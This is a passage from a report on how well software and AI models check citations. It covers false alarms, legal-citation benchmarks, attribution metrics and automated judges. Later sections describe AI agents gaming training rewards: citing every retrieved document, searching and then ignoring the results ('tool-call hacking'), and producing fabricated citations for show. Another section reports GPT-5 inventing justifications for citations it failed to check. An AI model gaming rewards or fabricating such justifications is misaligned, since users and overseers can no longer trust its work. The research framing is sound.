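A model's false-positive rate may also change after a conference has measured it. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of the real references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, although the researchers used the same model name, prompt and settings. Its detection rate rose from 75% to 91%. If 2% of references did not exist, the share of flagged references that were actually nonexistent would have fallen from 18% to 11%.

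### When a database finds nothing

In *HALLMARK*, models raised more false alarms when they had access to search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12.7% of real references when working from memory and, in runs from the same month, 43.1% when it could call bibtex-updater. The researchers found that models with search tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing, although real papers are often missing from at least one database.

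To test this explanation, the researchers searched three databases for every title without using the models. They then applied three fixed rules to the same results.

| Rule | False references caught | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if most databases lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Requiring all three databases to agree cut false alarms by a factor of 15, but it missed most of the false references because many of them have a real title with the wrong authors or venue. To catch these as well, bibtex-updater flags a reference if no database has it or if a record contradicts it. This lets it catch 82% of false references while flagging only 5.1% of real ones.

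In the tests for *CiteCheck*, web search improved all three models, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's average F1 score from 55.1 to 78.3. Whether search helps or harms depends on what the system infers from an empty result.

Sometimes a search returns nothing because the service failed. During the *HALLMARK* tests, one database rejected the researchers' access key, and another had begun to require one. A program that treats a failed lookup as "no such paper" will flag real references as nonexistent. Using proper keys and slowing the requests down reduced the share of references with an unfinished lookup from 54% to 10%. The run also finished sooner, because the program no longer wasted time on retries.

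Checkers also tend to wrongly flag more real references when identifiers are missing. On average, 18 checkers flagged 44% of the real references to papers at ICML, another machine-learning conference, but only 9% of those to papers at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. In the public part of the collection, all the CVPR references have a DOI and none of the ICML ones do. The researchers recommend that a person make every decision, that each flag show which databases the software searched and what it found, and that authors be able to clear a flag by supplying a record of the paper.

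Another remedy was to give GPT-5.1 the results from bibtex-updater and let it decide. This cut the model's false alarm rate from 41% to 14%, still well above the 5% for bibtex-updater alone. The model also overruled correct findings. On its own, bibtex-updater caught 99% of references with the wrong authors, but GPT-5.1 caught only 48% with the same evidence. This supports letting fixed rules decide when they can settle the question.

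### Papers too new to recognize

A model working from memory can't recognize papers published after its training data ends, and many models treat unfamiliar papers as fake. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 76% on a separate set of 448 references from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the twelve models tested flagged between 59% and 89% of the real papers as fake. The exceptions included Claude Opus 4.7, at 7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 12%.

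Those two models might have seen the papers in training, so the researchers gave each model 150 titles and asked who wrote the papers. Opus accepted 84% of the papers whose authors it couldn't name, so memory doesn't seem to explain most of its success. Even these models struggled with the newest work. Fifteen of eighteen checkers wrongly flagged every one of 35 real preprints from February 2026.

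The researchers also tried telling models that their knowledge has a cutoff date and that they should answer "uncertain" when they couldn't recall a paper. GPT-5.1 stopped raising false alarms on recent papers, but only because it answered "uncertain" for 94% of them. It also gave that answer for 53% of the older references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 49% of the recent references and 9% of the older ones. Its false-positive rate on the rest fell from 19% to 10%.

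A newer model helps somewhat. GPT-5.4, whose training data ends about eleven months later than GPT-5.1's, wrongly flagged 41% of the real papers in the recent set, compared with 76% for GPT-5.1. Looking papers up works better, but three of the main databases can take weeks or months to add a new preprint, so failing to find a very recent paper is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

### Real papers with the wrong details

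If a reference names a real paper but gives the wrong conference, some people would call it a hallucination and others a mistake. Four of *HALLMARK*'s 14 types are ambiguous in this way, including a preprint cited as a published paper and an incomplete list of authors.

Conferences disagree about what counts as a hallucinated reference. Under ICML's 2026 instructions, a reference is hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title. Wrong venues, swapped author lists and a few missing authors don't count. ICLR also acted on references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information," and ACL didn't define the term. An author could therefore have a paper rejected at one conference for an error that another would ignore.

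The choice also changes which checker scores best. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the cascade scores 0.94 and bibtex-updater 0.74 when all 14 types count as fabrications. If flagging a real paper with wrong details counts as a false accusation, the cascade falls to 0.67 and bibtex-updater to 0.69. The cascade drops further because it flags 99% of such references, while bibtex-updater flags 60%. The researchers have published the type of each error, so anyone can recalculate the scores under their own definition.

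Conferences could avoid much of this dispute if the software reported what it found instead of a verdict. An author would know what to correct after reading "This paper appeared at NeurIPS, not ICML", while "No database has a paper with this title or anything close to it" would give a program chair a reason to investigate.

### Clean test references and messy real ones

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of checkers on two collections of references. The first has 3,586 real references with tidy records and 2,500 fakes that the researchers made by altering real ones. The second has 2,889 real references and 467 false ones from actual manuscripts, including their abbreviations and gaps. The researchers count a reference as fake if any important detail is wrong, allowing for normal variation.

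The table shows the share of real references that each checker wrongly flagged.

| Checker | Tidy collection | References from manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% |
| GPTZero | 17% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% |
| Shi and colleagues' system | 4% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on the tidy collection and 1,379 on the other. Anyone who had tested it only on clean records would have expected almost perfect precision. The real references caused this large difference. Shi and colleagues argue that their artificial fakes resemble natural ones, because GPTZero caught 72% of each, but that comparison doesn't cover real references.

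Their own system held up best. It reads the references from a PDF and compares each with a memory of papers it has already verified. If that fails, it searches the web and then looks for an official record in scholarly sources such as Google Scholar. A language model compares the details at each stage. The system caught 95% of the false references from manuscripts. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be about 27%, close to the 26% for *HALLMARK*'s cascade on held-back references. So two teams working separately with different data both got about three false alarms for every real catch. But each team tested its own system, so an outside test might give worse results.

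GPTZero's results are harder to reconcile. It flagged 47% of the real references here, yet it picked out only 9,000 (1.3%) of the 700,000 citations in ICLR's submissions for manual checking, according to Ali and Elawady. It may have applied further filters first. A conference should therefore measure false alarms on its own submissions, with the settings it plans to use.

### What "unresolved" is worth

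When Zhao and colleagues checked 100 references by hand, the software's label "existing" was right 97% of the time and "fabricated" 88% of the time. "Unresolved" was right only 43% of the time, mostly because the software had given that label to fabricated references.

How likely an unresolved reference is to be fake depends partly on how many of the references being checked are fabricated. A great many of Zhao and colleagues' references were, because models had written them from memory. *HALLMARK* tested bibtex-updater on 152 real references from biomedicine, a field the program wasn't designed for, and it left 71% of them undecided. If 2% of the references in a biomedical journal were fabricated and the program left 71% of the real ones undecided, at least 97% of its undecided references would be real.

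A language model with search tools classified all 152 undecided references, but using it raised the false-positive rate from 11% to 19%. An editor who treats "unresolved" as "probably fake" would wrongly suspect many honest authors, but someone checking a reading list that a chatbot wrote from memory would usually be right to drop whatever the software can't find.

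## How well software judges whether a real source supports a claim

Suppose the lookup finds *Harlow v. Dunmore Freight* at the right volume and page. The bakery's lawyer now knows the case exists, but not whether it allows lost profits for delay alone. Someone has to read the opinion and compare it with the memo. A model can read an opinion in seconds, and several research teams have measured how well models make the comparison.

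### Errors planted in real briefs

The most detailed test in law uses LePhantomCite, the benchmark from *Who Checks the Citations?*. Of its 1,300 short excerpts, 1,000 come from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots could have written them. The researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 excerpts are older models' statements of what a real case decided. The researchers checked them all against Westlaw, a paid legal database, and found only 42 correct.

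The table shows how the researchers made each type of error in the briefs and how often two AI agents caught it.

| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 caught | Claude Opus 4.8 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Invented a series of case reports, a volume and a page | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | Swapped in the name or citation of another real case | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page number | Chose a page between the start of the case and the right page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
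| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented holding | Had a model rewrite the holding to change its meaning | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The figures for misrepresented holdings also include the older models' wrong statements. Such errors also appear in real filings. In one Pennsylvania case, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show exactly what the defamatory statement said. *Blackwell* is a real case, but it contains no such ruling.

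The GPT-5 agent could choose from eight actions, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, searching the web and searching the text of an opinion. After each action, it updated a record in which it marked every citation, quotation and holding as correct, hallucinated or pending. It could take up to 30 steps per excerpt. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with similar search tools. Both models now have successors.

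On the 390 excerpts set aside for testing, the GPT-5 agent caught 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5 without tools. But about six in ten of the agent's flags pointed to text that was fine, and this low precision (40.8%) brought its F1 score down to 55.0%. Claude caught only 62.8% of the errors, but its precision of 76.1% gave it the best F1 score, 68.8%.

About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark are false. If each flag concerned one citation, these figures would mean that GPT-5 flagged about 40% of the correct citations and Claude about 6%. In a brief where only 5% of citations were false, about 10% of GPT-5's flags would be right, compared with 34% of Claude's.

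GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. At that rate, a brief with 40 citations would need nearly 180 steps. Many of the steps were wasted, and in 52% of excerpts the agent repeated a search that could return nothing new. It reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts. Reaching the limit accounted for 36.7% of the missed errors that the researchers examined, and lapses such as stopping early or answering in the wrong format accounted for another 30.6%. Better engineering could probably prevent many of these misses, even if the model understood law no better.

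### What closed databases hide

The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of them, Claude 11% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 66%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of them elsewhere, in one case by finding a federal court document that quoted the same citation. Claude often searched for the content of the opinion instead of its citation number, which can show that a case exists but not that the brief's citation number is right.

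Free databases often lack page numbers, which was a bigger problem. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no page numbers or no usable text. No agent could reliably catch a wrong page number in those conditions, though GPT-5 did much better than Claude with access to the same free database.

The researchers report that commercial services can charge up to $100 per query, but in Canada the free public database CanLII covers nearly all court decisions since 2001. One tribunal described checking whether a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII." A checker's error rate therefore depends on which sources it can access as well as on the model.

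Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms turned out to be real errors that the lawyers had made years earlier, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. GPT-5 found more than ten of these, and the researchers corrected their labels to count them as errors.

### Fewer invented cases, more cases to read

The researchers also asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft the same 92 legal documents, and checked more than 8,000 citations. Each model was the default in free ChatGPT when it was current. The share of citations that didn't exist or had the wrong case name fell from about 25% with the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The study didn't include newer models, so the rise may not have lasted.

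The newer models also put more citations in each document and chose less famous cases. Other sources had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o model. A lawyer is less likely to know the less famous cases and so has to read them.

The study didn't measure how often the models misstated the contents of real cases, so a falling fabrication rate wouldn't show that the documents had become more accurate overall.

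### The right case and the wrong page

When an agent misses a wrong page number in LePhantomCite, the cause could be the model's judgment or the lack of the page's text. To test judgment alone, Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave each model a paragraph with one citation marked and the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation gave no page. The model then had to say whether the source supported the paragraph's claim.

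Verma made false examples by changing real citations in three ways. The easiest replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document. A harder one replaced it with another case the same document cited earlier. The hardest kept the right case and changed only the page. The table gives results for five of the 14 model configurations on court opinions.

| Model | Unrelated case caught | Related case caught | Wrong page caught | Correct citations flagged |
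|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |

Across all 14 configurations and both kinds of document, the models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, which would make a mismatch easier to see, but didn't test this.

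A model can reject an unrelated case by its topic. Topic alone can't rule out another page of the right case, which usually discusses the same dispute and often the same area of law. The model has to identify exactly what the paragraph claims and find that claim on the page. The results suggest that the models often stopped checking once the topic matched.

In one example, the paragraph quoted a court's statement that a company's claims "must be analyzed in context." The altered citation led to page 371 of the opinion, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified it by attributing to the case a sentence that wasn't on the page. It invented a similar justification for about two-thirds of the errors it missed, so an explanation from the model is poor evidence that it checked the citation.

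When GPT-5 failed to flag a wrong page and the paragraph contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. A plain text search would have found most of those mismatches and so caught many of GPT-5's errors. It makes sense to run one before asking a model.

Verma also told the models to look for quoted words and to check that the page supported the specific claim rather than the general topic. On court opinions, the share of wrong pages they caught rose by 10 to 28 percentage points, but they also flagged more correct citations. For Claude Opus 4.6, detection rose from 36.5% to 51.5% and false alarms from 4.1% to 5.1%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, detection rose from 59.2% to 77.9%, but false alarms tripled to 36.4%.

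Suppose a brief cites 40 cases and misstates two, and the models catch misstated holdings as often as they caught wrong pages. With the stricter instructions, Claude would flag about three cases, one of them misstated. Gemini would flag about 15 and catch one or two of the misstatements. If reading a case costs $50, checking the flagged cases would cost about $150 with Claude and $770 with Gemini, compared with $2,000 for all 40.

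That is a useful saving, but if Claude passed a case, the chance that it was misstated would fall only from 5% to 2.6%. With the invented figures from the decision rule, the stakes needed to make reading a case worthwhile would rise from about $1,053 to about $2,000. A lawyer with $10,000 at stake on each case should still read them all.

Three legal analysts labeled a sample of Verma's examples and agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time. Some of the altered citations may therefore still support the claim, which would mean the models did slightly better than their scores in the table. The wrong-page examples also test a model's skill better than they measure the harm from its mistakes, because a judge may lose only a minute if the right passage is seven pages earlier in the same opinion.

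Citing a case that courts have declined to follow would be worse. Verma created errors of this kind by replacing the cited case with an earlier one that the cited case had criticized or distinguished. A court distinguishes an earlier case by explaining why it doesn't apply. Models caught between 68% and 100% of these errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 91% of the distinguished cases and 81% of the criticized ones, and flagged none of the correct citations used for comparison. These results are encouraging, but there were only about 35 errors of each kind.

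### Attribution outside law

Outside law, researchers usually call this problem attribution. Under the standard definition, from Hannah Rashkin and colleagues at Google, a statement is attributable to a source if a typical reader would agree that "According to this source, [statement]" is true. The reader must first be able to understand the statement, so a sentence that begins with "it" may need its context.

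This definition doesn't require the source to be right, and neither does a support check. Even a perfect attribution checker would pass a claim that correctly reported a ruling that was later overturned.

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) credits ALCE, a 2023 benchmark, with establishing citation recall and citation precision as measures for individual statements. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statement. If the memo cites *Harlow* and *Pike* for one sentence, and *Harlow* supports all of it while *Pike* is about something else, that sentence has 100% recall and 50% precision. According to Verma, even the best models tested on ALCE lacked complete citation support half the time.

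Two Stanford studies found similar problems in commercial products that are now old. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues examined four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in their answers, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Varun Magesh and colleagues later tested AI legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which draw on the companies' own databases. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, counting an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it claimed support from a source that didn't provide it.

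### Search assistants and research agents

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured invented references and unsupported content separately. The benchmark has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two further questions. The models had to cite sources, and an automatic judge tried to find each source and read its full text. A claim failed if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support the content.

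One failed claim concerned SimpleQA, a set of test questions. The model cited the right paper but said the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge," when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A database lookup would have passed this citation, as would most people who hadn't read the paper.

The next table gives the results for research questions. The last column shows how often a claim would still fail after a perfect check had removed every claim with a wrong reference. It isn't in the paper but follows from the other two columns.

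| Model | Claims that failed | Reference wrong | Failed among the remaining claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, from memory | 75.3% | 28.1% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 84.0% | 38.6% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 24% |

For Claude with search, learning that the reference is right raises the chance that the claim is sound from 70% to 76%. For GPT-5.2 with search, the chance rises from 47% to 51%. Checking that a source exists therefore helps little in judging whether it supports the claim, and it helps less when models search the web, because few of their references are wrong.

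Fan and colleagues suggest that models learn the titles of papers because titles appear widely online, while the details often appear only in the full text. Many papers are also PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. Search didn't always help. On legal questions, for example, GPT-5.2 failed on 33.5% of claims without search and 35.6% with it.

Deep-research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, also cite real sources that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim. For each of the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.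 GPT-5.4's sources supported only 48% of its claims, and removing broken links would have changed almost nothing, because only 1 of its 2,159 link checks failed.

Newer models didn't always have higher support rates. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest, at 77%, while its successor, Opus 4.6, had 54%. More searching also seemed to lower support rates. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. They think the models confuse facts from different sources when they have to combine too many.

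The way the researchers matched claims to citations may explain part of that decline. When a passage ended with a citation, their software applied it to every earlier sentence that had no citation of its own. Some of those sentences may have been the model's own reasoning, which the source was never meant to support. The automatic judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported.

Other tests of research agents give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on the DRBench benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, another benchmark, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The tests use different questions, judges and rules for dividing a report into claims, so I wouldn't use any one of these figures to estimate the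 error rate of research agents in general.

Medicine has better evidence, because doctors have checked some of the results. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a tool called SourceCheckup to evaluate 58,000 pairs of medical statements and sources from seven models. Between 50% and 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources didn't support about 30% of individual statements, and nearly half of the answers weren't fully supported.

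Those models are old, but a later comparison suggests that how well sources support answers may improve more slowly than other qualities. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* compares ChatGPT's answers to the same questions in 2024 and 2026. The 2026 answers were better overall, and a larger share of their sources were high quality. The share of sources that fully supported the answer changed less, and the change wasn't statistically significant. The share of fully accurate answers rose from 86.9% to 93.4%, also not a significant change.

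### How far to trust an automatic judge

Most of these figures come from a model that judged another model's citations, so their accuracy depends on the judge's. To test their automatic judge, Fan and colleagues had two graduate students label about 120 claims, which took around ten hours. The judge agreed with the students' shared labels 97.0% of the time on references (whether the source was right) and 87.9% on content (whether the source supported the claim). The students agreed with each other 93.5% of the time on references and 92.5% on content. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a person on references and somewhat less reliable on content.

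*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an early version of the SourceCheckup study, found a similar level of agreement in medicine, with GPT-4's judgments matching those of doctors 88% of the time.

A judge that is right 88% of the time can badly distort a low error rate. Suppose sources fail to support 10% of a system's claims, and the judge is wrong about 12% of both supported and unsupported claims. It would correctly reject 8.8% of all claims and wrongly reject another 10.8%. The measured error rate would be almost 20%, and more than half of the rejected claims would be supported. As models improve, the judge's mistakes will make up a larger share of the errors it reports.

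Accuracy also varies with the material. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) tested specialized programs that score how well a source supports a claim, and found that some strong ones did no better than chance on certain collections. Claude Opus 4.8 was more consistent. On four collections, it scored a supported claim above an unsupported one 73% to 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

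Checking whether a source supports a claim may not require the most expensive model. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models on 624 pairs of claims and sources and found no statistically significant difference between them in judging factual support. But six language models had supplied the "correct" answers, so the test measured agreement with those models, and repeating a mistake they all made would have counted as a success.

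Taking a vote among several models doesn't solve this. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) points out that models disagree partly because each has its own threshold for what counts as support. Averaging the thresholds doesn't show which one is right, so the researchers measure the checkers against reliable labels. For a law firm, that would mean having a lawyer read a sample of the cases and comparing the lawyer's judgments with the model's.

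### Which errors remain, and how much harm they do

LePhantomCite contains 1,107 errors. If a database lookup caught every nonexistent citation and wrong case name, 760 of the errors (69%) would remain. More than half of those would be misrepresented holdings, and the rest would be split about evenly between wrong page numbers and misquotations.

If GPT-5's agent then checked everything and caught each type of error as often as it did in the test, about 160 errors would be left, nearly all of them wrong page numbers (84) or misrepresented holdings (70). The researchers chose how many errors of each type to plant, so real briefs will have a different mix, but the kinds of error left after checking would probably be the same.

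A misrepresented holding is much more serious than a wrong page or a misquotation because it changes what the law appears to be. Most of the wrong pages are in the right case, and the planted misquotations keep the original meaning. *Who Checks the Citations?* describes a misrepresented holding as the type of error most likely to distort the outcome of a case. That is the researchers' judgment, since none of these studies measured the harm errors caused.

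I think they are right about errors that nobody catches. The other side can expose an invented case far more easily than a misstated holding. If nobody reads the cited opinion, the judge may accept the argument and the wrong side may win.

A claim may be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. For example, a medical answer can give the right dose but cite a page that doesn't mention it. The failure rates from HalluHard and SourceCheckup therefore don't measure the share of claims that would mislead someone.

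Support also doesn't establish whether a source is good enough to act on. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats this as a separate question, which depends on factors such as a study's design, date and participants. A trial in healthy adults may fully support a statement about a drug's safety and still be a poor guide for a pregnant patient. Likewise, *Harlow* may fully support the memo's claim, but the judge in the bakery's case doesn't have to follow it if it comes from another state's courts.

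## How models and readers respond when only some claims are checked

The calculations so far assume that checking doesn't change how many errors a document is written with. For example, they assume a brief contains the same two misstated holdings whether the lawyer reads all 40 cases or none. But the people who write a brief, or the process that trains a model to write one, may adjust to the checks. If only the citations are checked, more work may go into citations and less into holdings, and more holdings could be misstated.

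The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in pay for workers whose jobs have several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach the basic skills on the test. A factory that pays by the piece has the same problem if it can count the output but can't easily judge its quality.

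In their model, pay is a fixed sum plus a rate for each thing the employer measures. The worker chooses the efforts t that maximize

**α·μ(t) − C(t)**

where α is the list of pay rates, μ(t) is the expected result on each measure, and C(t) is the personal cost of the effort. For much of the analysis, C depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another. If one task earns extra pay and the other doesn't, moving an hour to the paid task costs the worker nothing.

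Suppose a junior lawyer on a fixed salary willingly spends ten hours on a brief, two on citation details and eight on reading cases. The firm then adds a bonus for every citation that passes a lookup. If more time on citations always earns more bonus, the lawyer in the model stops reading cases. A real lawyer has other reasons to read them and would probably cut back less.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures of output exist. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on tasks that compete with it for attention. They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong rewards for results, and the rest to someone else. With citations, software can do the measurable part by copying each citation from a database record, so nobody has to choose between getting the volume number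 right and understanding the case.

A language model doesn't get tired, so the argument applies to it only by analogy. Training moves a model toward whatever raises its reward. If the reward covers only some qualities of an answer, training can make the others worse or better, and only experiments can show which effect is larger. In the *MCite-RL* tests, rewarding correct citations generally made the answers more accurate too.

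### Rewarding facts

The clearest experiment comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to write long factual answers. The reward used VeriScore's counts of claims:

**F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·R**

Here T is the number of verifiable claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that search results support. R is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control the importance of detail and relevance.

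The first term, which measures precision, can reward a model for leaving out claims. If an answer makes 40 claims and 20 are right, the term is 20/41, or 0.49. If the model keeps only the ten claims it rates most likely to be right, and all ten are right, the term rises to 10/11, or 0.91, but the reader loses ten correct claims.

The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

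| What the reward covered | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no extra training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
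| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision made the answers much more accurate but somewhat less useful. Adding a reward for detail improved both precision and detail but made the answers even less useful, because the model padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early test, someone asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about him, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A memo from a model trained this way might contain more true statements about contract law and fewer about the bakery.

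Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision makes answers shorter and less detailed, but in their table the number of supported claims rose when precision was the only reward. The "+1" in the formula may have helped, since it limits an answer with a single correct claim to a score of 0.5.

An earlier stage of training did make the answers less detailed. The model learned to imitate whichever of ten answers had the highest precision, and the number of supported claims fell by a quarter while precision rose by 11 points. That stage also taught the model a new format for its reasoning, so selecting for precision may not be the only cause. A different method, which trained the model on pairs of answers of similar length, kept the detail but lowered the win rate to 37.8%.

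The relevance reward fixed most of this when the weight on detail was low. The padding came back at the higher weight, where doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward, not far below the 0.1 for a relevant answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar precaution, adding rewards for general quality and format, and a penalty for excessive length, to a factuality reward.

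This evidence is still limited, partly because the model is small and old. Software or other models also produced all the scores, so nobody knows whether human readers would have noticed the drop in win rate from 50% to 43.5%.

### Rewarding citations

A search agent rewarded for citing evidence can score well by citing every document it retrieves. The training method in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) guards against this "citation hacking". A language model scores from 0 to 1 how fully the cited documents support each step toward the answer, and sets a penalty of up to 1 for irrelevant citations.

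*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a loophole that is harder to see. Developers often reward research agents for well-formed tool calls and correct final answers, and an agent can earn both rewards by running searches and then ignoring the results. Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking. Its signs are that the agent comes to rely on a few tools and that changing the content of the search results doesn't change its reasoning or its answer. They observed an existing agent, DeepResearcher, using a narrower set of tools as its training went on.

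The remedy includes an existence check. After each search, the agent must state whether the results helped and list the identifiers of the useful ones. It gains a point if the identifiers are real and the format is consistent, and otherwise loses one. Since an agent could pass by listing any real identifier, another reward tests whether the agent's judgment depends on the evidence. Software degrades a passage that the agent called helpful, then measures the drop in the agent's probability of calling it helpful. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6, and no change earns nothing.

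Ma and colleagues report that their method reduced tool-call hacking. Like the *SelfCite* reward, though, this test can miss a misreading of the source.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether ordinary training has already taught models to produce citations for show. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models. Some were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and the others had been through post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. The table shows the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

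| | Neutral question | Question that asks for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Post-trained models had a fabrication rate of about 45% when the question asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations, so length explains only part of the increase. The increase also depends on the scoring. Under the rules Naboulsi preregistered, before a correction, the rate for post-trained models rose to 57.2% instead of 73.7%. Adding three models to the sample barely changed the increase for post-trained models, but one of the three was a base model that also fabricated more when asked for citations.

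An answer with more citations is also more likely to include a fake one. If each citation has a 30% chance of being fabricated, an answer with four citations has a 76% chance of containing at least one fake. Adjusting for the number of citations made the effect much smaller but didn't eliminate it.

Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer that used only surface features of the citations, not whether they were real. It rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. An evaluator who counts sources without opening them would therefore reward fabricated citations.

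That doesn't prove that such evaluators caused the increase in fabrication, and Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven." Most of the increase appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and before any training on preferences or rewards. Naboulsi had also predicted that the increase would be largest for questions about obscure but real works, and it wasn't. The models may simply have been following instructions when they supplied the citations the question asked for.

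The most important question here is whether rewarding models for citing real sources makes them worse at citing sources that support their claims. It also has the least evidence. Naboulsi's results cover only invented references, not real works cited for claims they don't support. The research agents that Onweller and colleagues tested were far better at providing working links than at citing sources that supported their claims. The multitask argument could explain this gap, but so could the fact that support is harder to get right. To test the question directly, researchers could reward one copy of a model for citing real sources and another for citing supporting sources, then compare how often each copy's sources support its claims.

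### A correction that removed the quotation marks

People can respond to a partial check in a similar way. In a July order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) of Delaware's Court of Chancery describes a brief that a lawyer had revised with generative AI and filed on January 22. Five days later, the other side told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law.

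The lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day. It removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people with a duty to a company almost always have a personal financial stake in it. *Perconti* is a real case, but it is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea. The day after the correction, the lawyer told the court that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced."

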